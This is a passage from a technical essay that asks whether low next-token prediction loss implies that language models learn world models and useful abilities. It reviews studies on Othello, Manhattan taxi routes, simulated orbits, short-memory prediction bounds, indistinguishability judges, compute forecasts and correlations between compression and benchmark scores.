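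This is good evidence that training on the next token alone can make a network track hidden states, including distinctions that matter only for later tokens. But the processes tested were tiny, with at most five hidden states and three symbols. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the space of beliefs to be far too large for a network to hold. A real model would have to store a compressed version, and nobody knows what it would drop. They also did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs by the rule. And someone had already built a Transformer by hand that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without any linear representation of the beliefs, so perfect prediction does not require one.

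### Authors and board games

For human writing, much of the hidden state is the writer. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas has argued that a language model predicts the next word by inferring the beliefs and aims of whoever probably wrote the words so far. Shai and colleagues treat each writer as a separate process within the training data, so the model has to work out from the context which writer it is reading and what state that writer is in. But researchers can't calculate what a model should believe about a real author, so they have nothing to compare its activations with, and they have turned to domains where the hidden state is known.

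The best-known example is Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Transformers on lists of moves without showing them a board. The networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, could recover the board position. Shai and colleagues' theory explains this by treating the position as the belief state, because it determines which sequences of moves can follow.

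Later work has complicated the result. Probes gave different results depending on whether they described the board in the standard way or flipped it according to whose turn it was, which suggests that a network may store a state differently from the way people would. Other researchers examined a network's computations and found what they called a bag of heuristics rather than one coherent model of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes both findings and concludes that probing cannot show which of the many things recoverable from a network the network uses.

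### A street map of Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves can be even weaker evidence of a world model than a probe result. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 keeps no information about the discs played, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, its loss is also close to the minimum, because its probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills up. A near-best predictor can therefore track none of the state, at least in a game designed so that the state rarely affects the next move.

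Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network treats whole sequences of moves correctly. It should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and if the states differ, it should allow some continuation after one sequence but not the other. They tested Transformers trained on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed an origin, a destination and directions such as north or east. One set of 2.9 million routes contained only shortest paths, another contained shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third contained 91 million random walks.

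The networks looked excellent on the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
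| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Some continuations distinguish one state from another, and the last column gives the share of these that the network also treated as distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. To check whether a network with a correct map could produce these faults through occasional errors, they added errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

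Because of this incoherence, the shortest-path network handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, the share fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random, and 74% when three quarters were.

These failures don't refute the theorem about the best predictor. Shortest paths contain no detours, so a perfect predictor of shortest paths could behave in any way after a detour. The failures do show that a corpus can be easy to predict without being informative about the world behind it, and that broader data help a great deal. The random-walk network's failure is harder for a defender of the sufficiency argument to explain, because its training data covered the city far more freely and it still failed half the time to recognise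 that two different routes led to the same place.

The results for Othello follow the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The synthetic-game network did well on both tests and kept playing legally after forced moves. The championship network did badly on both tests and started making illegal moves as soon as moves were forced. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games reveal less about the rules. Language models available at the time had a similar weakness on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the seating completely. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1.

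### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues used the example of Kepler, whose laws predicted the positions of the planets, and Newton, whose laws of motion and gravity explained them and applied to much else. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the positions of the sun and planets into 20 billion tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter Transformer to predict them. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

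They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the correct answer for 1% of the positions in our own solar system. A network that already represented something equivalent to Newton's law should have learned this easily, but its force arrows were poor. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. The true law is

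$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

with $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the masses and $r$ for the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

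Some of this failure is expected. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows an ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine every later position. A predictor can therefore be perfect on these data using only Kepler's geometry. A planet's own mass also barely affects its orbit, so the training data contain almost no information about it, although it appears in the force formula. But the data do contain distance, and three of the five formulas left it out. The network had evidently not organised its predictions around a simple physical state that it could reuse.

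In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford (2026) traced much of the problem to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the training. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token with its own, initially random, vector, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the published network, they found that it had only partly learned this, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. Their experiments on simple waves suggested that more data would help only slowly and wider vectors hardly at all, but using fewer bins helped greatly.

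Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not accumulate. Their Transformers fitted ellipses to the orbits. To get something like Newton's law, they also had to limit how many past positions the network could use. In Newton's physics, a planet's next position over a short interval depends only on its present position and the one just before. With a long context, the network continued the curve, as Kepler would have. With a short one, they report that it developed representations of force.

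This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Transformers can't learn physical laws. It helps the sufficiency argument less, because researchers who already knew Newton's answer chose the restriction that led to it. Lower loss alone did not favour forces over ellipses, and no one knows the corresponding restriction for the human mind.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how networks generalise in simpler worlds. In one, a walker moves left or right along a line of five positions. A Transformer trained on these moves always predicted legal ones. The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different walks that ended in the same place. It scored 0.48, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.27 for an untrained network. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78. This may be because a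 recurrent network has to carry the position in its memory, while a Transformer can look back at the moves.

In Othello, pretraining did not raise the Transformer's score on this measure (0.70, against 0.71 without it). When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often had errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks seemed to group positions by the moves available immediately. The theorem implies that the best predictor cannot do this, since two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later. Shai and colleagues found the opposite in their two-bit process, where the network kept such distinctions. The difference may come from the sizes of the two worlds or from the methods. Shai and colleagues looked for a state in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether further training makes use of it.

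### Nearly equal predictions, different representations

A more general question is whether two models that predict almost identically must be alike inside. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, answer it for a class of models that includes GPT-style language models. Each of these models turns the context into a vector, called its embedding, and ends by comparing the embedding with a vector for each token. The better the two match, the higher the token's probability.

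If two such models give exactly the same probabilities in every context, their embeddings are known to be the same up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, provided the vectors span the whole available space. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this need not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation comes close to turning one model's embeddings into the other's.

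Two models can make nearly identical predictions while their embeddings are arranged very differently. Suppose one model's token vectors are arrows of equal length around a circle, and each context's embedding is close to the arrow of its likeliest token. A second model has the same arrows in a different order, with each cluster of embeddings moved along with its arrow. The likeliest token in every context is the same in both models, but different tokens come second because each arrow has different neighbours. "Cat" might be next to "dog" in one model and next to "Tuesday" in the other. If the arrows in both models are then made longer, the likeliest token takes nearly all the probability, so the difference between the two sets of predictions shrinks towards zero while the embeddings stay as different as before.

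This construction needs predictions that are nearly certain, and much of ordinary text is uncertain. A model that ranked "Tuesday" second to "cat" would lose bits whenever the actual word was "dog". The result therefore applies most directly where each input has one right answer. Nielsen and colleagues found the effect in practice in that setting, where networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks ended up with more similar predictions and representations, which gives some reason to expect large models to converge. The researchers also defined a stricter distance between sets of predictions and proved that models close by that measure must have similar embeddings. However, training does not minimise that distance, and even exact agreement constrains only the last step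 of the computation. Two networks could compute the same embedding in different ways, one by reasoning from clues and the other by recalling similar stories.

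## How close to the best possible prediction is close enough

The Connect 4 program that ignored the discs came close to the lowest possible loss only because its designers had picked a game in which the state rarely matters. Nobody designed human writing to have that property. For ordinary text, whether a near-best predictor tracks nearly everything, and whether scaling gets near enough, depends on how many bits an ability saves and how hard it is to save them.

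### Three bits in a novel

Suppose Sutskever's detective novel has eight suspects and the clues settle which one is guilty. A model that has followed none of the clues gives each suspect a probability of 1/8, so its loss on the name is 3 bits, while a model that has solved the case has no loss there. Solving the case therefore lowers the total loss by at most 3 bits, or 0.00003 bits per token over a novel of 100,000 tokens.

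Chinchilla's excess loss of about 0.16 nats (0.23 bits) per token adds up to about 23,000 bits over the whole novel, and the culprit's name accounts for 3 of them. Predicting the author's commas slightly better would lower the loss by more than predicting the name perfectly. The average loss therefore barely reflects the ability that the example was meant to show.

A proponent can reasonably reply that the same ability helps predict many other texts, since court judgments, bug reports and medical case histories also end in something that the earlier evidence determines. If one token in a thousand were determined by earlier evidence in this way, and following the evidence saved one bit each time, the saving would be 0.001 bits per token, over thirty times the saving for the novel.

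The clues also help well before the last page. A reader who suspects the gardener is less surprised by the mud on his boots and by his nervous answers. Measurements support this in a general way. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, ran four base models on 500 long library books and 500 long scientific papers, giving them increasing amounts of the preceding text. The loss fell with each of twelve successive doublings of the context, without levelling off. They also cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the last one. Shuffling kept all the words but made them less useful for predicting what followed, so the models were using the order of distant passages as well as their vocabulary.

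Finally, a small saving per novel becomes large across a whole corpus. Chinchilla's training corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would hold 14 million such novels, and saving 3 bits on each would save 42 million bits, or about 5 megabytes. Even if a compressor's weights counted toward the compressed size, adding a sizeable mystery-solving component would reduce the total as long as the component took up less than that.

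These replies make it plausible that training rewards the ability, but the average loss is still not a useful measure of it. A model could save its next 23 bits per novel by getting better at spelling, genre or solving mysteries, and the loss would be the same in each case.

### Predicting with a short memory

A theorem from the year before the Transformer appeared shows how much a predictor can forget and still do well on average. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, consider a predictor that sees only the last $\ell$ tokens and gives the true odds of the next token given those. This is the best Markov model of order $\ell$. They compare it with an ideal predictor that knows the source and remembers everything. Let $I$ be the mutual information between past and future, meaning the total number of bits that knowing the whole past saves on the whole future.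 Then

$$\text{average excess loss of the short-memory predictor} \;\le\; \frac{I}{\ell}$$

The proof uses a block of $\ell$ tokens. Text before the block can save at most $I$ bits on the tokens inside it, since $I$ measures all the help that the past gives. At each position, the short-memory predictor sees at least every token since the block began, so it can only be missing text from before the block. Its extra loss there is at most what that earlier text would have saved. These extra losses add up to at most $I$ bits over the block, or an average of $I/\ell$ per token. Informally, tokens that surprise the predictor also give it information about the past it has forgotten, and it can gain at most $I$ bits this way.

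If a source repeats the same random string of a million digits forever, each digit depends on the one a million places back, but the past reveals only the current place in the string, which takes about 20 bits to specify. The theorem guarantees an average excess loss of at most 0.01 bits with a window of 2,000 digits. In practice, about 40 digits are enough to recognise the place.

The theorem limits the average error but not where the errors fall. A predictor that has forgotten chapter three may do very well for 300 pages and then fail at the one word that depends on it. Sharan and colleagues concluded that average error is a poor measure for training and testing language models, because no single short passage contains the message of a story. They mention *Sunspring*, a short film written by a neural network. Most of its sentences make sense individually, but it has no plot.

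Real models don't necessarily reach low loss by ignoring distant text. A Markov model has to learn the odds of the next token separately for each possible window, and with OLMo 2 1B's vocabulary there are about $10^{50}$ windows of just ten tokens, more than any corpus could contain. A network with a low loss must have found regularities that hold across windows, and some of them may be long-range.

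The size of $I$ matters as well. Lufkin and colleagues estimated how much information a stretch of text shares with the equally long stretch after it. The amount grew in proportion to the length raised to a power of about 0.6, over three orders of magnitude, with no sign of a ceiling. Their estimate was based on the models' savings, which need not equal the true quantity. If the growth continues, $I$ has no finite value for endless text and the theorem gives no guarantee. But short windows would still do well on average. In their data, each doubling of the context saved about a fifth less than the doubling before, so the loss from ignoring the distant past still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than $1/\ell$.

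Existing models also have difficulty learning to use this distant information. In a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, the loss at short contexts soon reached nearly its final value, while the loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. Training on longer passages does not always help. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models of up to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, varying only the length of the passages. The loss on separate language-modelling tests improved up to about 8,192 tokens and then got worse, and scores on closed-book questions peaked at about 2,048. They think training does less to store an answer in a model's weights when the model can find that answer in its context. If so, two models with the same loss may differ in how well they recall facts that are not in the context.

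### What a judge can tell

Small prediction errors add up over a long text. An ideal reader who knows the true probabilities $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$ can judge whether a human or the model wrote a text by multiplying the odds in favour of a human author by $p/q$ for each token. When a human wrote the text, the logarithm of this ratio is on average the model's excess loss. An excess of 0.01 bits per token therefore gives the reader an average of 1 bit of evidence after 100 tokens, which only doubles the odds. After 1,000 tokens it gives 10 bits, which multiplies the odds by about 1,000.

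The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether a model can solve a detective novel. Suppose a model is perfect except that it can only guess evenly among eight suspects. One human-written novel then gives the judge 3 bits of evidence that a human wrote it, or odds of 8 to 1, and ten novels give 30 bits, or about a billion to one. If the model writes the novels, the judge can identify it faster, because it accuses the wrong suspect seven times in eight. To fool the judge over ten novels, a model would have to solve nearly all of the cases. Being indistinguishable from human writing over long stretches is therefore a more demanding requirement than having low average loss.

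Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, make the connection precise. They consider a checker that reads a prompt and the next $k$ tokens and flags anything that looks wrong. For any checker at all, the difference between how often it flags the model and how often it flags real text is at most

$$\sqrt{k\,\varepsilon/2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's excess loss in nats per token. To guarantee a difference of no more than one percentage point over 1,000 tokens, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 0.0000002 nats. That is about 800,000 times smaller than the estimate for Chinchilla. The bound is a guarantee against the worst case, so a model may well pass particular checkers with a far higher loss.

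Their main theorem requires less because it only covers checkers of limited size. Suppose a developer trains a network to the lowest loss possible at its size, then trains a slightly larger one. If the loss hardly improves, the first network's text is nearly indistinguishable from the training text for every small checker. If some small checker could tell them apart, a larger network could contain both the model and the checker, lower the probability of whatever the checker flags, and so predict better. If enlarging the network brings no such gain, no such checker exists. The developer doesn't need to know what the checkers are, so this is an argument that lowering the next-token loss also improves long passages.

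"Hardly improves" is a strict condition. For one percentage point over 1,000 tokens, the improvement must be less than 0.000000025 nats per token, about 800 times smaller than the saving from solving the detective story. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss at each size. It covers recurrent networks and prompts drawn from the training distribution, so it doesn't apply to unfamiliar tasks. The network stays reasonably small, but the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially with $k$. Some growth of this kind seems unavoidable. Cao and Vempala point out that checking a solution to a logic puzzle can be easy when finding one is extremely hard. If the training text contains such puzzles followed by their solutions, a model that passes every small checker has to solve them.

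### Epoch's direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI, use the ideal judge to estimate how much compute advanced AI would need. They assume that a model is competent at a task if its output can't be distinguished from that of competent people. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's chess from another grandmaster's, and nearly all games are shorter than that, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. A model's k-performance is the number of moves or tokens a judge needs to tell the difference.

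Their method has three steps:

1. Choose how long a text the model must be able to write without detection. They took the production of scientific papers as the task that would transform the economy, and Epoch's staff guessed the length needed, with the typical paper of about 5,600 tokens as a guide.
2. Allow for human judges, who are slower than an ideal one. The staff's median guess was that a person needs 53 times as much text.
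3. Work out the excess loss at which such a judge needs that much text, and read the compute off the Chinchilla scaling law.

A judge who starts undecided about whether a person or a model wrote a text needs odds of 9 to 1, or about 3.2 bits of evidence, to be 90% sure. A judge 53 times slower than the ideal needs 53 times as much text to reach those odds. For the slower judge to need a whole paper's worth, the model's excess loss must be about 0.03 bits per token. By the original Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.33 bits per token, eleven times too high. Reaching 0.03 would take roughly five million times Chinchilla's compute by the same formula, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The largest training run at the time had used around $10^{25}$.

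Barnett and Besiroglu regard such a figure as a soft upper bound, since an AI might become very capable without ever passing for a human. They also expected algorithms and hardware to improve quickly and spending to grow quickly. With those trends included, Epoch AI's forecast gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029, though the forecasters said this was not their considered view.

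In a review of the method, Sempere (2023) singled out the assumptions that indistinguishability is enough for human-level performance and that today's scaling laws will continue to hold. The method also applies a law fitted to internet text to scientific papers, and relies on two numbers that nobody had measured. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure one of them, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. In May 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for the two numbers and found that some pushed the median date back by decades. By then, Besiroglu and other colleagues had corrected the Chinchilla constants, which lowered Chinchilla's estimated excess loss by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would under the original formula.

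The forecast is hard to score because its median date has not yet come, and its upper bound on compute would still be correct if transformative AI arrived early by some other route. The single slowdown factor looks like the weakest part of the method because it assumes that people miss the same share of every kind of evidence. A human reader will overlook thousands of slightly wrong word frequencies but notice at once that the detective in a story has accused the wrong person. A model could therefore fool a human judge despite a fairly high loss, or be caught despite a very low one, depending on whether it gets the important things right.

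### What it costs to get closer

The Chinchilla formula implies that if a developer divides compute between model size and data in the best way, the excess loss falls as a power of compute $C$:

$$\text{excess loss} \;\propto\; C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With the original constants, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the exponent $\gamma$ is about 0.154. If the exponent is lower, the same reduction in excess loss takes far more compute. At 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the excess loss by only 11%, since $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$.

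| Exponent | Cut in excess loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it | Compute needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | 30% | 90 times | 3 million times |
| 0.05 | 11% | 1 million times | $10^{20}$ times |

The essay *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* notes that halving the excess loss doubles the time a judge needs to tell the model from a human. Even with the better exponent, a model that can fool a judge for two pages instead of one takes 90 times as much computation to train. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, so laboratories don't have to meet the whole increase with more hardware.

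In the five-million-fold example, the best division of compute between model size and training data calls for about $10^{16}$ training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens, roughly a thousandth of that. If the supply stopped at 14 trillion tokens, the formula's data term alone would leave an excess of 0.12 bits per token over the best possible prediction, however large the model became. Epoch's human judge would then recognise the model's writing after about 1,400 tokens, a quarter of a scientific paper.

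The formula's floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues took to be the entropy of text, is also uncertain. It is the loss that their kind of model would approach with unlimited size and data, and it may be higher than the entropy. If so, the true excess is larger than the estimates here. No efficient predictor could fully close such a gap, because part of it comes from text like the lists of numbers and their prime factors.

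The trouble is not confined to codes and large primes. Sharan and colleagues proved, under an unproved but plausible assumption about the hardness of certain logic problems, that some sources with simple descriptions are extremely expensive to learn. A source with $n$ hidden states and an alphabet of $d$ symbols can require an efficient learner to see about

$$d^{\,c\,\log n/\varepsilon}$$

symbols to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best average loss, where $c$ is a constant. Halving $\varepsilon$ squares the amount of data. They constructed these sources to be difficult, and the scaling laws measured on real text are much kinder. But a source that is easy to describe, and that an ideal predictor would learn quickly, can still be out of practical reach.

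### Weighting the tokens that matter

The average loss can hide poor predictions of rare but important tokens, so a developer could give those tokens more weight. Sharan and colleagues suggested scoring the model only at chosen points, which in practice resembles testing it on questions instead of running text. They also suggested giving more credit for correctly guessing uncommon words, because the ordinary average gives too much weight to words like "a" and "the". In support of this concern, Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context gets longer, a growing share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable, and those tokens no longer help distinguish a good model from a better one.

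If the culprit's name counted a thousand times as much as any other token, solving the case would reduce the loss by about 0.03 bits per token instead of 0.00003, which is large enough to notice. The extra weight would also strengthen the training signal for this ability, much as Li and Teng's larger share of rare tasks in the training data does.

If the weight depends on which word actually comes next, however, the true probabilities no longer get the lowest score. In the party invitations, "bottle" has a true probability of 3/4, but if the score counts three times as much when the next word is "dish", the best score comes from giving each word 1/2. A weight that depends only on the position in the text avoids this problem, but the developer has to know in advance which positions test something important. That is easy for the last page of a detective novel but hard for most of the internet.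 Sharan and colleagues also suspected that their theorem could be extended to weighted averages, in which case a predictor with a short memory might do well on those too.

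## Do models that compress better also perform better?

In principle, an average loss can hide almost any weakness. To find out how much it hides in practice, researchers measure how well various models predict new text, test the same models on knowledge, programming and mathematics, and compare the results. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether people can use what a model tracks.

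### Thirty-one models

Huang and colleagues made the best-known comparison, using 31 base models that anyone can download. Nineteen were general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics, and their sizes ranged from 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each of three areas, they collected about 100 million characters of text from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They compared each model's bits per character on this text with its average score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

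| Area | Text to predict | Benchmarks | Models in the fit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages from the Common Crawl archive | 5 | 19 | −0.935 |
| Programming | Python code from GitHub | 3 | 28 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers from the arXiv preprint server | 4 | 19 | −0.953 |

A correlation of −1 would mean the models lay exactly on a falling straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation. With all three areas averaged, the correlation was −0.93, and a model's average score was typically about three points off the line. Rewording the questions can easily change a benchmark score by that much.

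The limit of 1,900 tokens on preceding text suits the benchmarks, whose questions are all short. Without it, a model that could use more preceding text would have compressed better but not scored higher on the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because these no longer predict arbitrary text, and because of the common belief that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and that later training changes it little. A critic of the sufficiency argument would want that belief tested.

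LLaMA-65B is nine times the size of Mistral 7B, but the two compress mathematics papers almost equally well, at 0.441 and 0.443 bits per character, and their average mathematics scores are 34.9 and 35.0. The relation between compression and scores became much weaker when Huang and colleagues used text that didn't match the test, comparing mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For a test in which models solve mathematics problems by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave the best fit.

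The linear relationship between compression and scores cannot continue indefinitely. In the knowledge area, the worst compressor, Falcon-7B, used 0.649 bits per character and averaged 47.9 points, while the best, Llama 2 70B, used 0.527 and averaged 63.1. A line through these two models rises about 1.2 points for each hundredth of a bit saved and would reach 100 points at about 0.23 bits per character. Nobody knows whether web pages are that predictable. If their entropy is higher, a model could predict them as well as possible and still score below 100 on this line.

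### Leaked questions and test formats

If a model was trained on the test questions, its high score is a poor measure of its ability. To find such models, Huang and colleagues looked at the fifth of the tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probability. If even these probabilities were high, the model had probably been trained on the question. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen series appeared to have been trained on practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on both practice and test problems from MATH, a harder set. Huang and colleagues excluded them from the mathematics fit. Qwen-72B averaged 58.1 in mathematics, while Jamba-52B, which compresses the papers equally well, averaged 42.7.

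This is a reasonable way to treat outliers, because the models were excluded for failing a separate check, not for lying off the line. But the check would miss practice problems that only resemble the test. DeepSeek's code models consistently scored above the line in programming. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had trained them on private data suited to the tests, but could not verify this and kept the models in the analysis.

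The format of the questions mattered even more. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to computer science. Testers usually show a model the question with its four options and ask for a letter. Because some developers train their models on multiple-choice questions, Huang and colleagues showed only the question and counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Switching to the usual format raised Yi-34B's score from 55.0% to 76.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 41.9% to 27.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It also made the correlation with compression much weaker.

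The correlation was at least as strong on benchmarks where models had to write out their own answers as on the four, out of twelve, where they chose the most probable answer. It was −0.951 on TriviaQA, where models answer trivia questions in their own words, and −0.881 on HellaSwag, where they pick the most likely continuation of a described event. Choosing the most probable answer is itself a kind of text prediction, so the study may partly measure prediction twice, but this overlap doesn't explain the result.

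### What size and training data contribute

Larger models trained on more and better data compress text better and also score higher on tests. The two measures would rise together across models of different sizes even if size raised scores on knowledge tests only by giving a model more room to memorise facts, and improved compression for a different reason. So we can't infer from the correlation whether improving a model's compression by some other means would raise its scores.

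Comparing models of similar size reduces this problem. For the seven models in the knowledge area with six or seven billion parameters, the correlation in the published scores is −0.81, compared with −0.935 for all nineteen. Without Mistral 7B, the best compressor and top scorer of the seven, it weakens to −0.67. For the six largest models it is only −0.31, but their scores all lie between 61.0 and 63.2, so a change in prompt wording that shifts scores by a point or two can reorder them. Size evidently accounts for a good part of the strong correlation in this area.

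In programming, models that compress better also perform better, even when they are about the same size. Among the ten models with six or seven billion parameters, average scores range from 8.5 to 46.6, and the correlation between score and compressed size is −0.96. These models differ mostly in how much code they were trained on, and training on more code makes a model better at both predicting code and writing it.

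Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, also compared seven models of about seven billion parameters each. They ranked the models by how well they compressed code from 2023 and by their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The two rankings were identical except that two neighbours, LLaMA-7B and Llama 2 7B, changed places. The rankings for compressing scientific papers and for MMLU scores matched less closely. InternLM-7B compressed the papers worst of the seven but came fourth on MMLU. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, ranked first on code compression and HumanEval but sixth on paper compression and MMLU, so compressing one kind of text well does not make a model good at everything else.

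Li and colleagues also showed why fresh text is important. LLaMA-65B compressed the 2017 to 2022 versions of Wikipedia articles to about 3.6% of their original size, but the 2023 versions of the same articles to only 4.7%. Its loss on the older versions was probably low partly because it had seen them, or very similar text, during training.

### A line or a curve?

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) first repeated the programming comparison with more advanced code models and found no clear relation between bits per character and scores.

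They suspected the tests were at fault. A base model asked to write a function may leave a placeholder such as "todo", because unfinished files are common on GitHub, or it may write correct code in a layout that the scoring program can't read. Some developers also mix exercises that resemble the tests into pretraining, which raises their models' scores.

Xuyang and colleagues therefore gave every model a little extra training, which they called format annealing. It used 4,995 examples from public sources that the models had already seen, rewritten in the format of the tests. They stopped training a model once no more than 1% of its answers on a separate test were empty. For StarCoder2-3B, empty answers fell from 136 to 1. They then tested the models on nine benchmarks, which covered writing, explaining, reasoning about and repairing code in several programming languages. They measured compression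 on 17 million characters of code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

With these changes, the relation reappeared in a different form. The *logarithm* of the average score was linear in bits per character, with a correlation of −0.956. If $S$ is the score and $x$ the bits per character,

$$\ln S = a - b\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = e^{\,a-bx}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each equal cut in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. A straight line fitted to the scores themselves had about twice the error, 0.115 compared with 0.057, though an error in a score and an error in its logarithm are not strictly comparable.

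Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang and colleagues found a straight line because their data covered only the tail of this curve. Suppose the score doubles with every 0.1 bits per character saved, from 10 points at 0.4 bits to 20 at 0.3 and 40 at 0.2. Midway between 0.25 and 0.2 bits, the curve gives 33.6 points and a straight line joining its ends gives 34.1, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. Midway between 0.4 and 0.2 bits, the curve gives 20 points and the straight line 25, which would be noticeable.

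Huang and colleagues' programming results do cover a wide range, from 0.393 to 0.225 bits per character, but a straight line and an exponential curve fit them equally well. Bits per character has a correlation of −0.94 with the average score and, by a calculation from the same table, −0.94 with the logarithm of the score. The older data are therefore not enough to tell which shape is right. The curve can't hold at the highest scores, because no score can exceed 100%. Gains must shrink as models approach full marks, as they probably already have on HellaSwag, where the larger models all score above 80%.

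If the relation is a curve, it supports the sufficiency argument over the range where it holds, because each further cut in loss would raise scores by more than the one before. But Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing fits on the same models, so the curve needs testing on other models. The fit was also worse on single tasks. Scores for repairing code were widely scattered, and scores for SQL, a language for querying databases, followed compression much less closely than scores for Python did. On McEval, a multi-language test, there was no logarithmic relation, partly because Qwen models kept writing repetitive or meaningless text after their answers and dropped to single-digit scores. The close fit was for an average over many tasks, and it appeared only after extra training had taught the models to answer in the right form.

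### Models with the same loss

Comparing models of different sizes that have the same loss is a direct way to separate the effect of loss from that of size. A small model trained for a long time can predict as well as a large model trained briefly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer and design. In their three largest runs, they tested a saved copy after every 43 billion tokens.

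On all twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss got the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models showed a similar pattern, except early in the training of the largest model. These comparisons are much stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, because they hold loss fixed while size and training length vary. If size helped in some way that the loss didn't reflect, the larger models should have scored higher.

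On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese, scores were no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then began to climb. In the 28 smaller runs, which stopped at 500 billion tokens or fewer, no model got clearly above chance on these four.

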